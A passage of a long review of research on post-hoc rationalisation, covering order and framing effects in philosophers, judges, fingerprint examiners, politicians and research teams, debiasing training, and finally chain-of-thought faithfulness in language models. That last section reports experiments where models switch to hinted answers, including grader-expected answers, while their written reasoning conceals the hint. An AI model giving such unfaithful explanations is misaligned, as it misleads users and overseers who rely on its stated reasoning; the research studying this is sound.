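| Borghi and colleagues | 504 people in the UK | Cognitive reflection and inhibitory control | Present | Probably not for reflection; inconclusive for inhibitory control |
| *Do individuals selectively apply their scientific reasoning ability* | Two experiments | Skill in evaluating scientific evidence | Present | No |
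| Cefala and colleagues | 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the UK | Abstract reasoning and education | 18 points | Not overall; education widened it on science and narrowed it on immigration |

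## Whether professional expertise protects, 2006 to 2026

Numeracy and reasoning tests measure skills that people can use on any subject. Professional training is narrower and gives people years of practice with one kind of problem. If anyone can ignore what is irrelevant to such a problem, a specialist should be able to. Researchers have tested this by changing something that should not matter, such as the order of the questions, and checking whether specialists' judgements move less than other people's.

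### Philosophers and the order of two cases

Moral philosophers often test theories against their judgements about imaginary cases. In the best-known pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. Most people accept flipping the switch but not pushing the man.

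Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases like Push and Switch to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied the order. People who read Push first tended to condemn the push and then judge the switch almost as harshly. People who read Switch first tended to accept the switch but still condemn the push. Among philosophers, 73% of those who read a pushing case first rated the two cases alike, against 54% of those who read it second. Order affected philosophers about as much as the comparison groups, and this was also true of philosophers with a doctorate who specialised in ethics.

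Later in the questionnaire, participants gave their opinion of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse, since the man's body stops the boxcar, whereas the death on the side track does nothing to help the five. Among the philosophers, 46% of those who had read Push first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who had read Switch first.

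By that point all the philosophers had read the same two cases. If they had been judging the cases by the doctrine, the order of the cases should not have affected their opinion of the doctrine. It seems more likely that the order affected whether they saw a difference between the cases, and that those who saw one then favoured the principle that would justify it. This is close to rationalisation as Schwitzgebel and Ellis define it, because an irrelevant factor influenced the judgement and the justification leaves that factor out.

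The shift was larger when the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases to push in the same direction. This pair concerned the question of moral luck, for example whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely.

| Share endorsing the doctrine of double effect | Order that makes cases seem alike | Order that makes cases seem different |
|---|---|---|
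| Philosophers, by order of Push and Switch | 46% | 62% |
| Philosophers, both pairs arranged | 28% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists with doctorates, both pairs arranged | 29% | 62% |

Non-philosophers' opinions of the doctrine did not depend on the order of the cases, perhaps because they did not connect an abstract principle with stories they had read much earlier. In a blog post on the study, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel suggested that philosophical skill here looks like "skill in choosing principles to rationalize, post-hoc". One reader, Jeremy Pierce, objected that working out principles from judgements about cases is a respectable way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem was the hidden influence of order, which the philosophers would not accept as a reason.

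The evidence about principles was already mixed in 2012. Philosophers' views on moral luck also shifted with the order of the cases, but their views on whether causing harm is worse than allowing it did not. For non-philosophers, the reverse was true.

### Familiarity, reflection and a failed replication

Three years later the same researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, tried to create the conditions in which expertise was most likely to reduce bias. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) reports their test of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared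 with 49 for the others.

The extra time did not reduce the effect of order, and philosophers were again about as affected as other academics. Among the philosophers, 77% said they already knew the boxcar problem and the doctrine, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups was any less affected by the order. Of the professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike when they read Switch first and 56% when they read it second. Among other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that their expertise protected them.

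The study also included a problem made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 on average. 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 32% when they were described as lives saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

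The psychologist David Mandel has argued that such a reversal can be reasonable, because people may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answered that experts would know the numbers were meant to be exact. They also pointed out that the wording influenced people less on the second problem they read, which Mandel's explanation does not predict.

The most striking result from 2012, however, did not recur. This time 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Push or a similar case first, and 59% after reading Switch first. The margin of error allows a shift of up to 6 points in the expected direction, well below the earlier 16. Unlike in the 2012 study, half the philosophers had to reflect, and about half read about dropping a man through a trapdoor instead of pushing him. Only 66 philosophers new to this research took part under conditions close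 to the original, too few to settle whether the 2012 result holds.

One result did go in the same direction as the earlier findings. Among philosophers who had read the trapdoor case, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face manner was morally better than harming at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. Non-philosophers showed no detectable difference. There is good evidence that irrelevant factors sway philosophers' judgements about cases, but much weaker evidence that philosophers then choose principles to match those judgements.

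### Two objections from philosophers

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, finds the 2012 results puzzling because philosophers have read these cases before, taught them, and sometimes published on them. Whether or not they are good judges, they should report the opinions they formed years ago, whatever order the questions come in. Those who were affected by the order may therefore have had no settled opinion, or one they knew to be unsteady. If they would not have built a theory on such an opinion, the experiment does not threaten philosophical practice.

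Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from using them better. The political philosopher John Rawls wanted moral theory to rest on "considered judgments", which are confident and stable over time, and a careful philosopher might discard the rest. By her count, only 42% of philosophers and 34% of ethics specialists showed the effect of order on the doctrine. These figures are minimums, because people who moved in opposite directions would cancel out.

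The 2015 study was partly a response to an early version of this argument. If philosophers with unsettled opinions had been responsible for the effect, those who reported stable opinions should not have shown it, but they did. Rini answered that people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable on a questionnaire, and that researchers should test philosophers on judgements they rely on in their own work. That would be a better test, but if philosophers cannot tell which of their opinions are stable, they will also have trouble discarding the unstable ones.

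Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, raise a different doubt. A person may learn something from the first case that properly changes her view of the second. They call this an updating effect, and distinguish it from a genuine ordering effect, which remains after people have seen all the cases. Memory and perception also depend on order, so if people distrusted every judgement that depends on order, they could trust hardly anything.

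Schwitzgebel accepted the distinction but doubted that professional ethicists learn much from reading a boxcar case yet again. He also noted that participants judged the doctrine after reading all the cases, so the 2012 shift was a genuine ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's standard. That reply depends on the 2012 shift, the one finding that did not recur. The disease problem is stronger evidence because the wording changed philosophers' answers to the first version they saw, before they could have learned anything from another.

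### Later tests of philosophers

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), broadened the question to five biases in a large preregistered study of moral philosophers and laypeople. In one story, Carl stands on a pier while a shark swims towards five people. He can draw it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants said whether Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, depending on the version. The difference in wording significantly changed laypeople's answers but not philosophers'.

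Across the five stories, both groups were biased. The average effect was smaller among philosophers, but the difference could have been due to chance. A preprint of the study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements* (Wiegmann and Horvath, 2020), reported that philosophers were less biased on two of the five, the shark story and a version of the disease problem. When Schwitzgebel asked whether these advantages would survive a correction for testing five biases at once, the reply was that only the disease result would. The wording of the disease problem still significantly affected philosophers.

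Horvath and Wiegmann also found that neither group judged an action differently when they imagined doing it than when they imagined watching someone else do it. Earlier researchers had reported this bias in philosophers. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, also sets aside a report that the smell of disinfectant influenced philosophers' moral judgements, because experiments of that type have generally failed to replicate. Some of the evidence that philosophers' judgements are biased has therefore weakened, but researchers have added other evidence. In one experiment, adding four options changed how ethicists judged pushing a man compared with doing nothing, but did not significantly change laypeople's judgements.

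This record is surprising because philosophers reason well in other respects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite studies in which philosophers scored higher than others on cognitive reflection and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better. Similarly, intelligence analysts judge risks for a living, but in a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues they were more likely than college students to change their answer to the disease problem when the wording changed.

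### The argument that experts rationalise more

Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that expertise can make rationalisation worse. They argue that people care a great deal about moral and philosophical questions, and that nothing outside the argument quickly shows people when they are wrong. Each argument also depends on many small decisions, such as which objections to answer and which authorities to trust, and a preference can influence all of them.

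Small biases can add up. Suppose an argument has five independent steps, and an impartial reader thinks each one is 70% likely to be right. She should give the whole argument a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A reader who likes the conclusion and rates each step at 80% will give it 0.8⁵, or about 33%. She doesn't seem very biased at any single step, but she ends up about twice as confident as the impartial reader.

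Like Kunda, Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that skill can expose weak justifications as well as supply new ones. But they think an expert's larger stock of facts, distinctions and theories may outweigh her skill at spotting weak arguments, and the bias blind spot could keep her from noticing her own bias. Their possible example is Immanuel Kant, who argued that masturbation was in one respect worse than suicide, and that servants and women should not vote. They admit nobody can prove what led him to these views, but the prejudices of his time are an obvious candidate.

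They also give reasons for doubt. There is little room for rationalisation on technical questions where nobody prefers a particular answer. Arguments also sometimes persuade philosophers of things they would rather not believe, such as Peter Singer's conclusion that well-off people should give most of their wealth to charity.

Some of the support for their argument has weakened since 2016. They relied partly on Kahan's findings that more reflective people show more motivated reasoning, but later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce them. They also described philosophers as at least as likely as others to choose principles after the fact, a claim the 2015 study only partly supports.

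The most direct test, by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), compared how well moral opinions matched behaviour among ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments at the same universities. Ethicists' opinions should match their behaviour unusually well if they discover moral truths and live by them, but also if they use their skill to justify whatever they already do. The correlation was low to moderate and about the same size in all three groups. Schwitzgebel and Ellis acknowledge that this counts against both the idea that ethicists rationalise more and the idea that they rationalise less. The evidence is still indirect, since people can fail to live up to their opinions for many reasons, and a correlation does not show how anyone arrived at an opinion.

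### Judges, lawyers and law students

Legal training seems to protect people better. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to decide how a statute applied to a dispute, and varied a politically charged detail that should have been legally irrelevant. In one problem, participants had to decide whether people who left reusable water containers in a desert had broken a law against littering. The people were described as either helping migrants who had crossed the border illegally or building a fence to keep such migrants out.

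Kahan and his colleagues also posed a problem in which a police officer had passed confidential information to a family-counselling centre. Among the public, 52% of egalitarian individualists and 53% of people with the opposite values found that the officer had broken the law when the centre supported abortion rights. When the centre opposed abortion, the groups diverged, and 60% of the egalitarian individualists found a violation.

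Judges' and lawyers' decisions did not vary with their values in this way, but law students were only modestly less biased than the public. Law students are presumably good at reasoning, so ability alone does not seem to explain the professionals' resistance. The study could not show whether practice had changed the professionals or whether less biased people stay in the profession.

The resistance was also confined to legal questions. On climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, their values divided the same judges as much as they divided the public. Agreement among judges does not prove that they were right, since a profession can teach its members the same mistake. The problems concerned fairly ordinary statutes, so the results are weak evidence about constitutional disputes in which judges disagree about which considerations the law allows.

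### Fingerprint examiners

In 2004 the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror discussed an experiment with Dave Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Charlton was certain that information about a case could not change an examiner's decision, and urged Dror not to waste his time. They went ahead, and *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) reported the result.

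Five experienced examiners each received a pair of prints, without knowing that they had declared the same pair a match about five years earlier. The researchers told them it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which implied that the prints came from different people. The examiners could use their normal laboratory equipment. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, one examiner still called the prints a match, three said they did not match, and one could not decide.

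Each examiner's decision was compared with his or her own earlier one, so differences in skill cannot explain the change. But only five examiners took part, the misleading story was unusually strong, and examiners may reach different decisions on the same prints even without a misleading story. Dror and Charlton followed up with six examiners and a larger set of prints, some with misleading information and some without. Most decisions stayed the same, and a few changed even without misleading information.

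Later work suggests that training partly protects against bias. A 2009 experiment tested the stage at which a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion. Outside information influenced both specialists and novices, but it influenced novices more. It biased the specialists towards caution, making them reluctant to declare that two prints came from the same person.

### Politicians and research teams

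Elected politicians regularly read policy evidence, but their job also requires them to defend positions. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians data comparing public and private service providers. The politicians tended to misread the data when it contradicted their views on privatisation. Their prior attitudes affected their answers more when they had more evidence to read, although the researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this bias.

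Christensen and Moynihan, in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, then asked people to justify their evaluations. This made politicians rely more on their prior attitudes and more likely to make mistakes, and they resisted correction more than members of the public did. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, expecting to justify a judgement usually made people more careful. Politicians may respond differently because they are used to justifying themselves to opponents and supporters in order to hold a position.

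Scientists face another kind of temptation, because a complicated dataset allows many reasonable analyses. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams produced more than 1,200 statistical models. About a quarter showed a clear negative effect, a sixth showed a clear positive effect, and the rest showed neither. The team members' expertise and prior beliefs explained very little of this variation.

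George Borjas and Breznau later re-examined the same teams in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, using the views on immigration policy that the researchers had stated before they began. Teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects on support for social policies, and teams that opposed it tended to report more negative ones, largely because they set up their analyses differently. Other participants rated the methods without seeing the results, and gave lower scores to methods used by teams with strong views on either side.

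The two analyses are compatible, because a belief can noticeably shift the average result while explaining little of the enormous spread around it. The researchers already held their opinions, so another difference between the teams could explain the link. There was also no lay group for comparison. If the link is causal, it resembles rationalisation on a larger scale, since researchers can defend each choice of method without mentioning in the paper the opinion behind it.

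### When expertise helps

Expertise can make people much more accurate without making them immune to bias. In a test of 37 fingerprint experts and 37 novices, the experts wrongly matched very similar prints from different people less than 1% of the time, while the novices did so more than half the time. An expert examiner is therefore a much better choice than a novice, but a misleading story about a bombing can still sway her judgement.

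Chess provides a clearer comparison, because players' strength is measurable. Horvath calculates that an average club player has about a 0.6% chance of beating an international master. Yet in one study, the order of chess problems influenced masters, and only grandmasters were unaffected. Horvath infers that resistance to bias may come only as a by-product of extreme skill. One study is weak evidence for that, but the inference fits with researchers' difficulty in identifying philosophers who resist bias.

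No experiment has compared professions while varying their working conditions, so explanations of the differences between them are partly guesswork. One plausible explanation is fast and clear feedback. A chess player who misjudges a position soon loses a piece and can use a computer to find her mistake, but nothing comparable shows an ethicist that she has misjudged a boxcar case. Andow (2015), however, argues in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable* that philosophers do receive enough feedback about their intuitions. Colleagues do tell a philosopher when her judgement is unusual, but they can hardly tell her that she would have judged differently if she had read two cases in the other order.

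Feedback cannot explain the judges' performance, because judges rarely learn quickly or conclusively that they were wrong. They do have rules about which facts count, and a profession that enforces those rules. A judge who decided the littering case by her opinion of migrants would have to justify her decision in writing without mentioning them, and other lawyers would look for the gap in her reasoning. Philosophers also argue about what is relevant, but they have no shared set of rules, and a researcher choosing among statistical models often has several acceptable options.

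Blinding does not rely on experts to resist bias, because an examiner who never hears about the confession or the bombing cannot be influenced by either. Dror and other researchers have also proposed that examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before they see the suspect's, so that the suspect's print cannot influence which features they look for. Research teams can similarly commit to an analysis before they see its results, though their opinions can still influence which analysis they choose.

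## Whether training in reasoning protects, 1984 to 2026

Training is meant to change how experts reason, so that their judgement is protected even when nobody has arranged to blind them to biasing information. Psychologists have tried methods ranging from a sentence of instructions to a semester of classes, and several have reduced bias. But most trials used problems whose answers didn't matter to the participants, whereas post-hoc rationalisation starts from a conclusion that a person already favours.

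### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) reused the death-penalty studies that students had judged so differently in 1979. They told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the reverse. A second experiment concerned the questions people choose to ask to learn about someone's personality. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair.

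A student who opposes the death penalty might reasonably object that a study of neighbouring states proves little, because states differ in many ways. If she checks whether she is being fair, she finds a sound criticism and no sign of bias. She can't see that she would not have thought of the objection if the study had supported her view. Telling her to be fair doesn't change how she searches for reasons, because she believes she is already being fair. Imagining the opposite result does change her search, because she then considers what she would have said about the same method if she had liked the finding. In effect, she applies Schwitzgebel and Ellis's Test B to herself.

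*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two less flattering explanations. People considering two possibilities may choose an answer halfway between them, or the exercise may make them feel uncertain, so that they choose a moderate answer. Either would make a biased person more moderate without improving her reasons, and would also make someone who was rightly sure less confident.

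Later results with brief instructions have been weaker. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), people evaluated a supplier after seeing a high starting figure that tended to raise their ratings. Those who considered the opposite said they were 68% likely to use the supplier again, compared with 74% for the others. Some of their other ratings were also lower, by about a third of a standard deviation, but their ratings of service were not. The reported effects are statistically significant at the usual threshold only because the researchers tested for a change in one direction.

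*What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026) tested related instructions using a police investigation with an innocent suspect. The researchers encouraged some of the 293 participants to concentrate on the evidence instead of the suspect, some to try to prove their own beliefs wrong, and some to do both. None of these instructions made judgements of guilt more accurate, although most participants had evidently understood them. The researchers suspect that the instructions were too brief, or so demanding that people fell back on intuition. Trying to prove oneself wrong is also a vaguer task than imagining that one particular study had found the opposite.

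### Answering to an unknown audience

Expecting to justify a judgement can also make people look for objections, depending on what they know about the audience. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to write down their thoughts on controversial issues, including capital punishment. Those who expected to justify their views to a liberal or a conservative shifted their opinions towards that person's. Others did not know their listener's views, so they couldn't choose a safe opinion. They wrote more complex thoughts that recognised points on both sides.

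Tetlock and two colleagues found in 1989 that people who had already stated a position tended to defend it. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to make people self-critical when they learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know the audience's views. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares how they reached their judgement as well as what it was.

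The Danish politicians made more errors when they had to justify themselves, but they met few of these conditions because they had already taken public positions. Even under good conditions, complex thoughts do not prove that a judgement is fairer, because a person may anticipate an objection just to have a reply ready.

### Games, videos and a racing team

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested single-session training. Some participants played a computer game that gave them practice and feedback on their own biased judgements. Others watched a video explaining the same biases, which included confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. The games reduced each bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The videos reduced each by at least 19% at both points. Participants also improved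 on types of problem that the training had not covered.

But everyone in those experiments knew they were answering questions about bias, so they may have been on their guard. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a 2021 review, counted training as carrying over to real behaviour only if researchers had measured that behaviour without participants knowing.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students in three professional programmes a training session that had reduced confirmation bias in the laboratory. The students also had to solve a business case as part of their studies, and nobody told them it was connected to the training. Because of scheduling, some did the case before the training and others did it afterwards. The average gap between the training and the case was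 18 days, according to PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*.

The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. A racing team has to decide whether to compete despite a history of engine failures. Racing is the worse choice, but someone already inclined to race can find plenty of support for it. Trained students were 19% less likely to choose to race than untrained students. The accepted manuscript and press reports gave the figure as 29%, but the published abstract now gives 19%, so this report uses 19%.

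The written answers matter more than the percentage because trained students gave fewer arguments for the worse choice, which suggests that the training changed how they searched for reasons. This is unusually direct evidence about the process behind rationalisation, but it comes from one experiment, and the students' only stake in the racing team was the one the case gave them.

A later experiment used the same case in its training. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested over half of the people who assess national risks, such as floods and terrorism, for one European government, comparing 56 of these analysts with students on master's programmes in risk. A 40-minute session reduced confirmation bias in both groups by about the same amount. Before the training, the analysts were already less biased than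 the students, even on questions outside their field, which the researchers had not expected.

Nobody took the tests twice without the training in between, so practice may account for some of the improvement. After the session, analysts still gave the biased answer to at least 35% of the questions on average, and students to at least 45%. Both groups also still thought they were less biased than other people. Participants who became more modest about this did not show a larger drop in confirmation bias, so learning to admit bias seems to be separate from learning to avoid it.

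### A semester of practice

*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) evaluated a much longer course, a semester of critical thinking at an American university. For each of five rules, the teacher began with an easy example that led students to state the rule and commit to it. In one example, a person eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Students also learned a jingle, "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls." For the rest of the semester, they met cases where the rule was harder to recognise or where they might have preferred to ignore it. A student who settled a question about capital punishment by ideology would be reminded of the rule she had accepted in the chocolate example.

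The researchers compared 113 students on this course with 284 on other introductory philosophy courses. Students read arguments that broke one of the rules and rated how much reason the facts gave for the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong), so lower scores were better. Sixteen months later, 94 of them answered new questions.

| Mistake in the argument | Trained: start | Trained: end | Trained: 16 months | Others: start | Others: end | Others: 16 months |
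|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a cause from a correlation | 4.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Forgetting that extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Continuing because of money or effort already spent | 5.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Ignoring a better alternative | 5.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Expecting independent chances to even out | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

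Trained students improved greatly on four of the rules. Nearly everyone did well on the fifth from the start. The improvement on causes seems to fade after the course, but the other students also did worse on the new question, so that question may just have been harder.

These effects are among the largest reported for such training, but there are reasons to expect smaller ones elsewhere. Students chose their own courses, only 28 of the trained students answered the final survey, and a single question tested each rule. One of the researchers had taught the course, and all the tests used the same format. The questions were about topics such as a crime law in Moldova, on which few American students have an opinion to defend.

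A broader estimate comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), which covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. On average, training improved performance by 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39), which would put the typical trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. This may be too high, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and there were signs that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished. Few trials show whether the benefit lasts outside the classroom. One exception is *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (2024), in which high-school students who had learned to avoid seeing causes where there were none still did better six months later, on a task with a different subject and layout.

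### Predictions with a score

Forecasting is a stricter measure because predictions can be checked against what happens. In 2011 an American intelligence agency began funding a tournament in which teams of researchers competed to predict world events. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed two years of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team Tetlock helped to lead. The 743 participants made over 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Participants trained in probability were more accurate, as were those with greater cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds.

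The project assigned volunteers to the training at random. The training taught them, for instance, to start with how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments, compared with no training. The gain was modest but well tested, on real questions that the course could not have covered.

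The tournament scored forecasts by their squared error. In the simplest version, a forecaster who gives an event a probability p receives (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it does not, and lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.81 and one who gave it 60% scores 0.36. The first forecaster may say, and even believe, that she was nearly right or that nobody could have foreseen what went wrong, but neither explanation changes her score.

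A score of this kind limits what people can gain by rationalising, but it doesn't show whether they have stopped. Trained forecasters could have become more accurate just by learning to look up past frequencies. Many of the questions on which people rationalise are also never scored. For example, no later event will show whether Dana was entitled to the extra change.

### Statistical training and welcome answers

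Training in reasoning faces a harder test when people want a particular answer. McKenna and Dunning found that people used invalid arguments to reach welcome conclusions about gun control, and that statistical training did not reduce the congeniality gap.

On their account, someone who has already reached a welcome answer by a shortcut has no reason to use the valid method she has learned. In *When Beliefs Collide with Evidence*, instructions on how to solve the problem did not reduce the gap either.

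Ballarini and Sloman's numerate students had received no training, yet their gap almost disappeared when they first had to choose from a list of interpretations. The list showed them the right method, much as considering the opposite makes a reader think about the other result. The study was small, but together with the 1984 experiments it suggests that able people often lack a prompt to use a method they already know. Bishop's course tries to provide such prompts through practice, so it would be worth testing its students on gun control or the death penalty instead of Moldovan crime.

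### Yudkowsky's warning and the rationality workshops

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays helped start an online movement of people who study bias to improve their own thinking, warned in 2007 that knowing about biases can make a person's thinking worse. He had once told his mother that experts who say they are 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time. He quickly added that she should apply this evenly, including to herself, and she replied with delight that she would use it all the time.

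Yudkowsky worried that learning a list of biases gives people an objection to any argument they dislike. He described an acquaintance who learned that experts are overconfident, dismissed them for it, and then trusted an elaborate forecast of his own. Yudkowsky then told the man that clever people are good at defending false beliefs. The next time they disagreed, the man accused him of being a clever arguer, without pointing to any flaw in his argument. Yudkowsky decided to teach audiences about biased scepticism at length before telling them anything about overconfidence.

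These are anecdotes, and the research he cited, by Taber and Lodge, concerned people who knew a lot about politics, not about bias. But the mechanism is plausible. It is Kunda's point about justification, with people drawing their excuses from psychology.

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit organisation with roots in the same movement, offers four-day workshops on thinking and getting things done. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* reports the organisation's own follow-up. Of 196 people who completed a survey shortly before a workshop, 135 completed another about a year later. On average, they were happier than before (by 0.19 standard deviations), more satisfied with their work (0.36) and more likely to say that they planned projects effectively (0.45). Their incomes and working hours had not changed.

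The study had no control group. The organisation had run a small randomised trial in 2012, but Keys explains that repeating it on a larger scale would have meant turning away willing participants for a year. He acknowledges that people may have improved anyway, that those who gained least may have ignored the second survey, and that the workshop may have taught participants which answers sound good. He checked several of these possibilities and thought none was likely to explain most of the improvement. Such checks can't replace a control group, but few providers of self-improvement courses publish anything as candid.

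The study provides very little evidence about bias. It included questions on four reasoning errors, and half the participants answered each question before the workshop and half afterwards, to prevent practice effects. For three of the errors, the researchers could not detect the bias even before the workshop, so they could not measure a reduction. The fourth question was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but people have to consider both cases to see it. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did. With about 60 people in each group, the margin of error on that 9-point difference is roughly 17 points. Participants were also never asked to judge evidence against their own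 opinions, so the study can't show whether Yudkowsky's fear is justified.

Nobody appears to have tested Yudkowsky's warning directly. Researchers could do so by teaching one randomly chosen group about biases and another about something unrelated, then asking both to criticise arguments for and against their own views. If he is right, the first group should find more bias than the second in arguments they dislike, but no more in arguments they like.

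Some results bear on this question indirectly. Among the risk analysts and students tested by Heerma van Voss and colleagues, those who already knew about cognitive biases were neither more nor less prone to confirmation bias before the training. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) examined people who had formed an opinion from a research study and then learned that the study was invented. Making them aware that people tend to keep opinions after the evidence for them is discredited helped them give up the opinion. But they had only just formed it and had little reason to defend it.

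Bishop and colleagues also included two arguments that broke none of the rules they taught. Sixteen months after the course, trained students rated both somewhat lower than the other students did (3.7 against 4.2, and 5.6 against 6.3). They may have become too suspicious or learned a healthy caution. Yudkowsky, however, was concerned about people who are suspicious only of the other side, and neither argument had a side that these students were likely to favour.

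## Stated reasons in people and in language models, 2023 to 2026

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also give reasons for their answers. Many write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text before the answer. For example, when asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model might write that the third side is 13 cm and that the three lengths add up to 30 cm. A reader can check the arithmetic, but correct arithmetic does not establish that the model found its answer this way. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the answer.

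An explanation can be unfaithful because it leaves out an influence, as the shoppers' explanations left out the position of the stockings. It can also be unfaithful because the answer would have been the same without the written steps. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's Test A checks whether people's justifications are idle in this second way.

Researchers test both problems in models with methods close to those that psychologists use.

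| Method | With people | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a cue and see whether the explanation mentions it | Position of stockings on a table | A hint at the answer in the question |
| Compare reported preferences with those fitted to the choices | Choices between homes | Choices on behalf of fictional characters |
| Ask for reasons for a choice that was never made | Swapped photographs | A false statement about the model's earlier choice |
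| Look for an answer that exists before the reasoning | Rarely possible | Measurements of the model's internal activity |

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining (2026)* points out that choice-blindness experiments could expose false explanations because the researchers had their own record of each choice. Such records are easier to get from models, because an experimenter can measure what happens inside a model as it writes and can give it the same question with and without a cue. The model doesn't remember the first trial, whereas a shopper asked to judge the same stockings twice would.

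### Hints that change the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in their prompts so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

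In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They gave the models six kinds of hint, including a user's own guess and what looked like leaked grading code. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints at a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young had another model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 70% of these cases overall, but the rate ranged from 40% to 90% between models and also depended on which hint was used.

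| Hint | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
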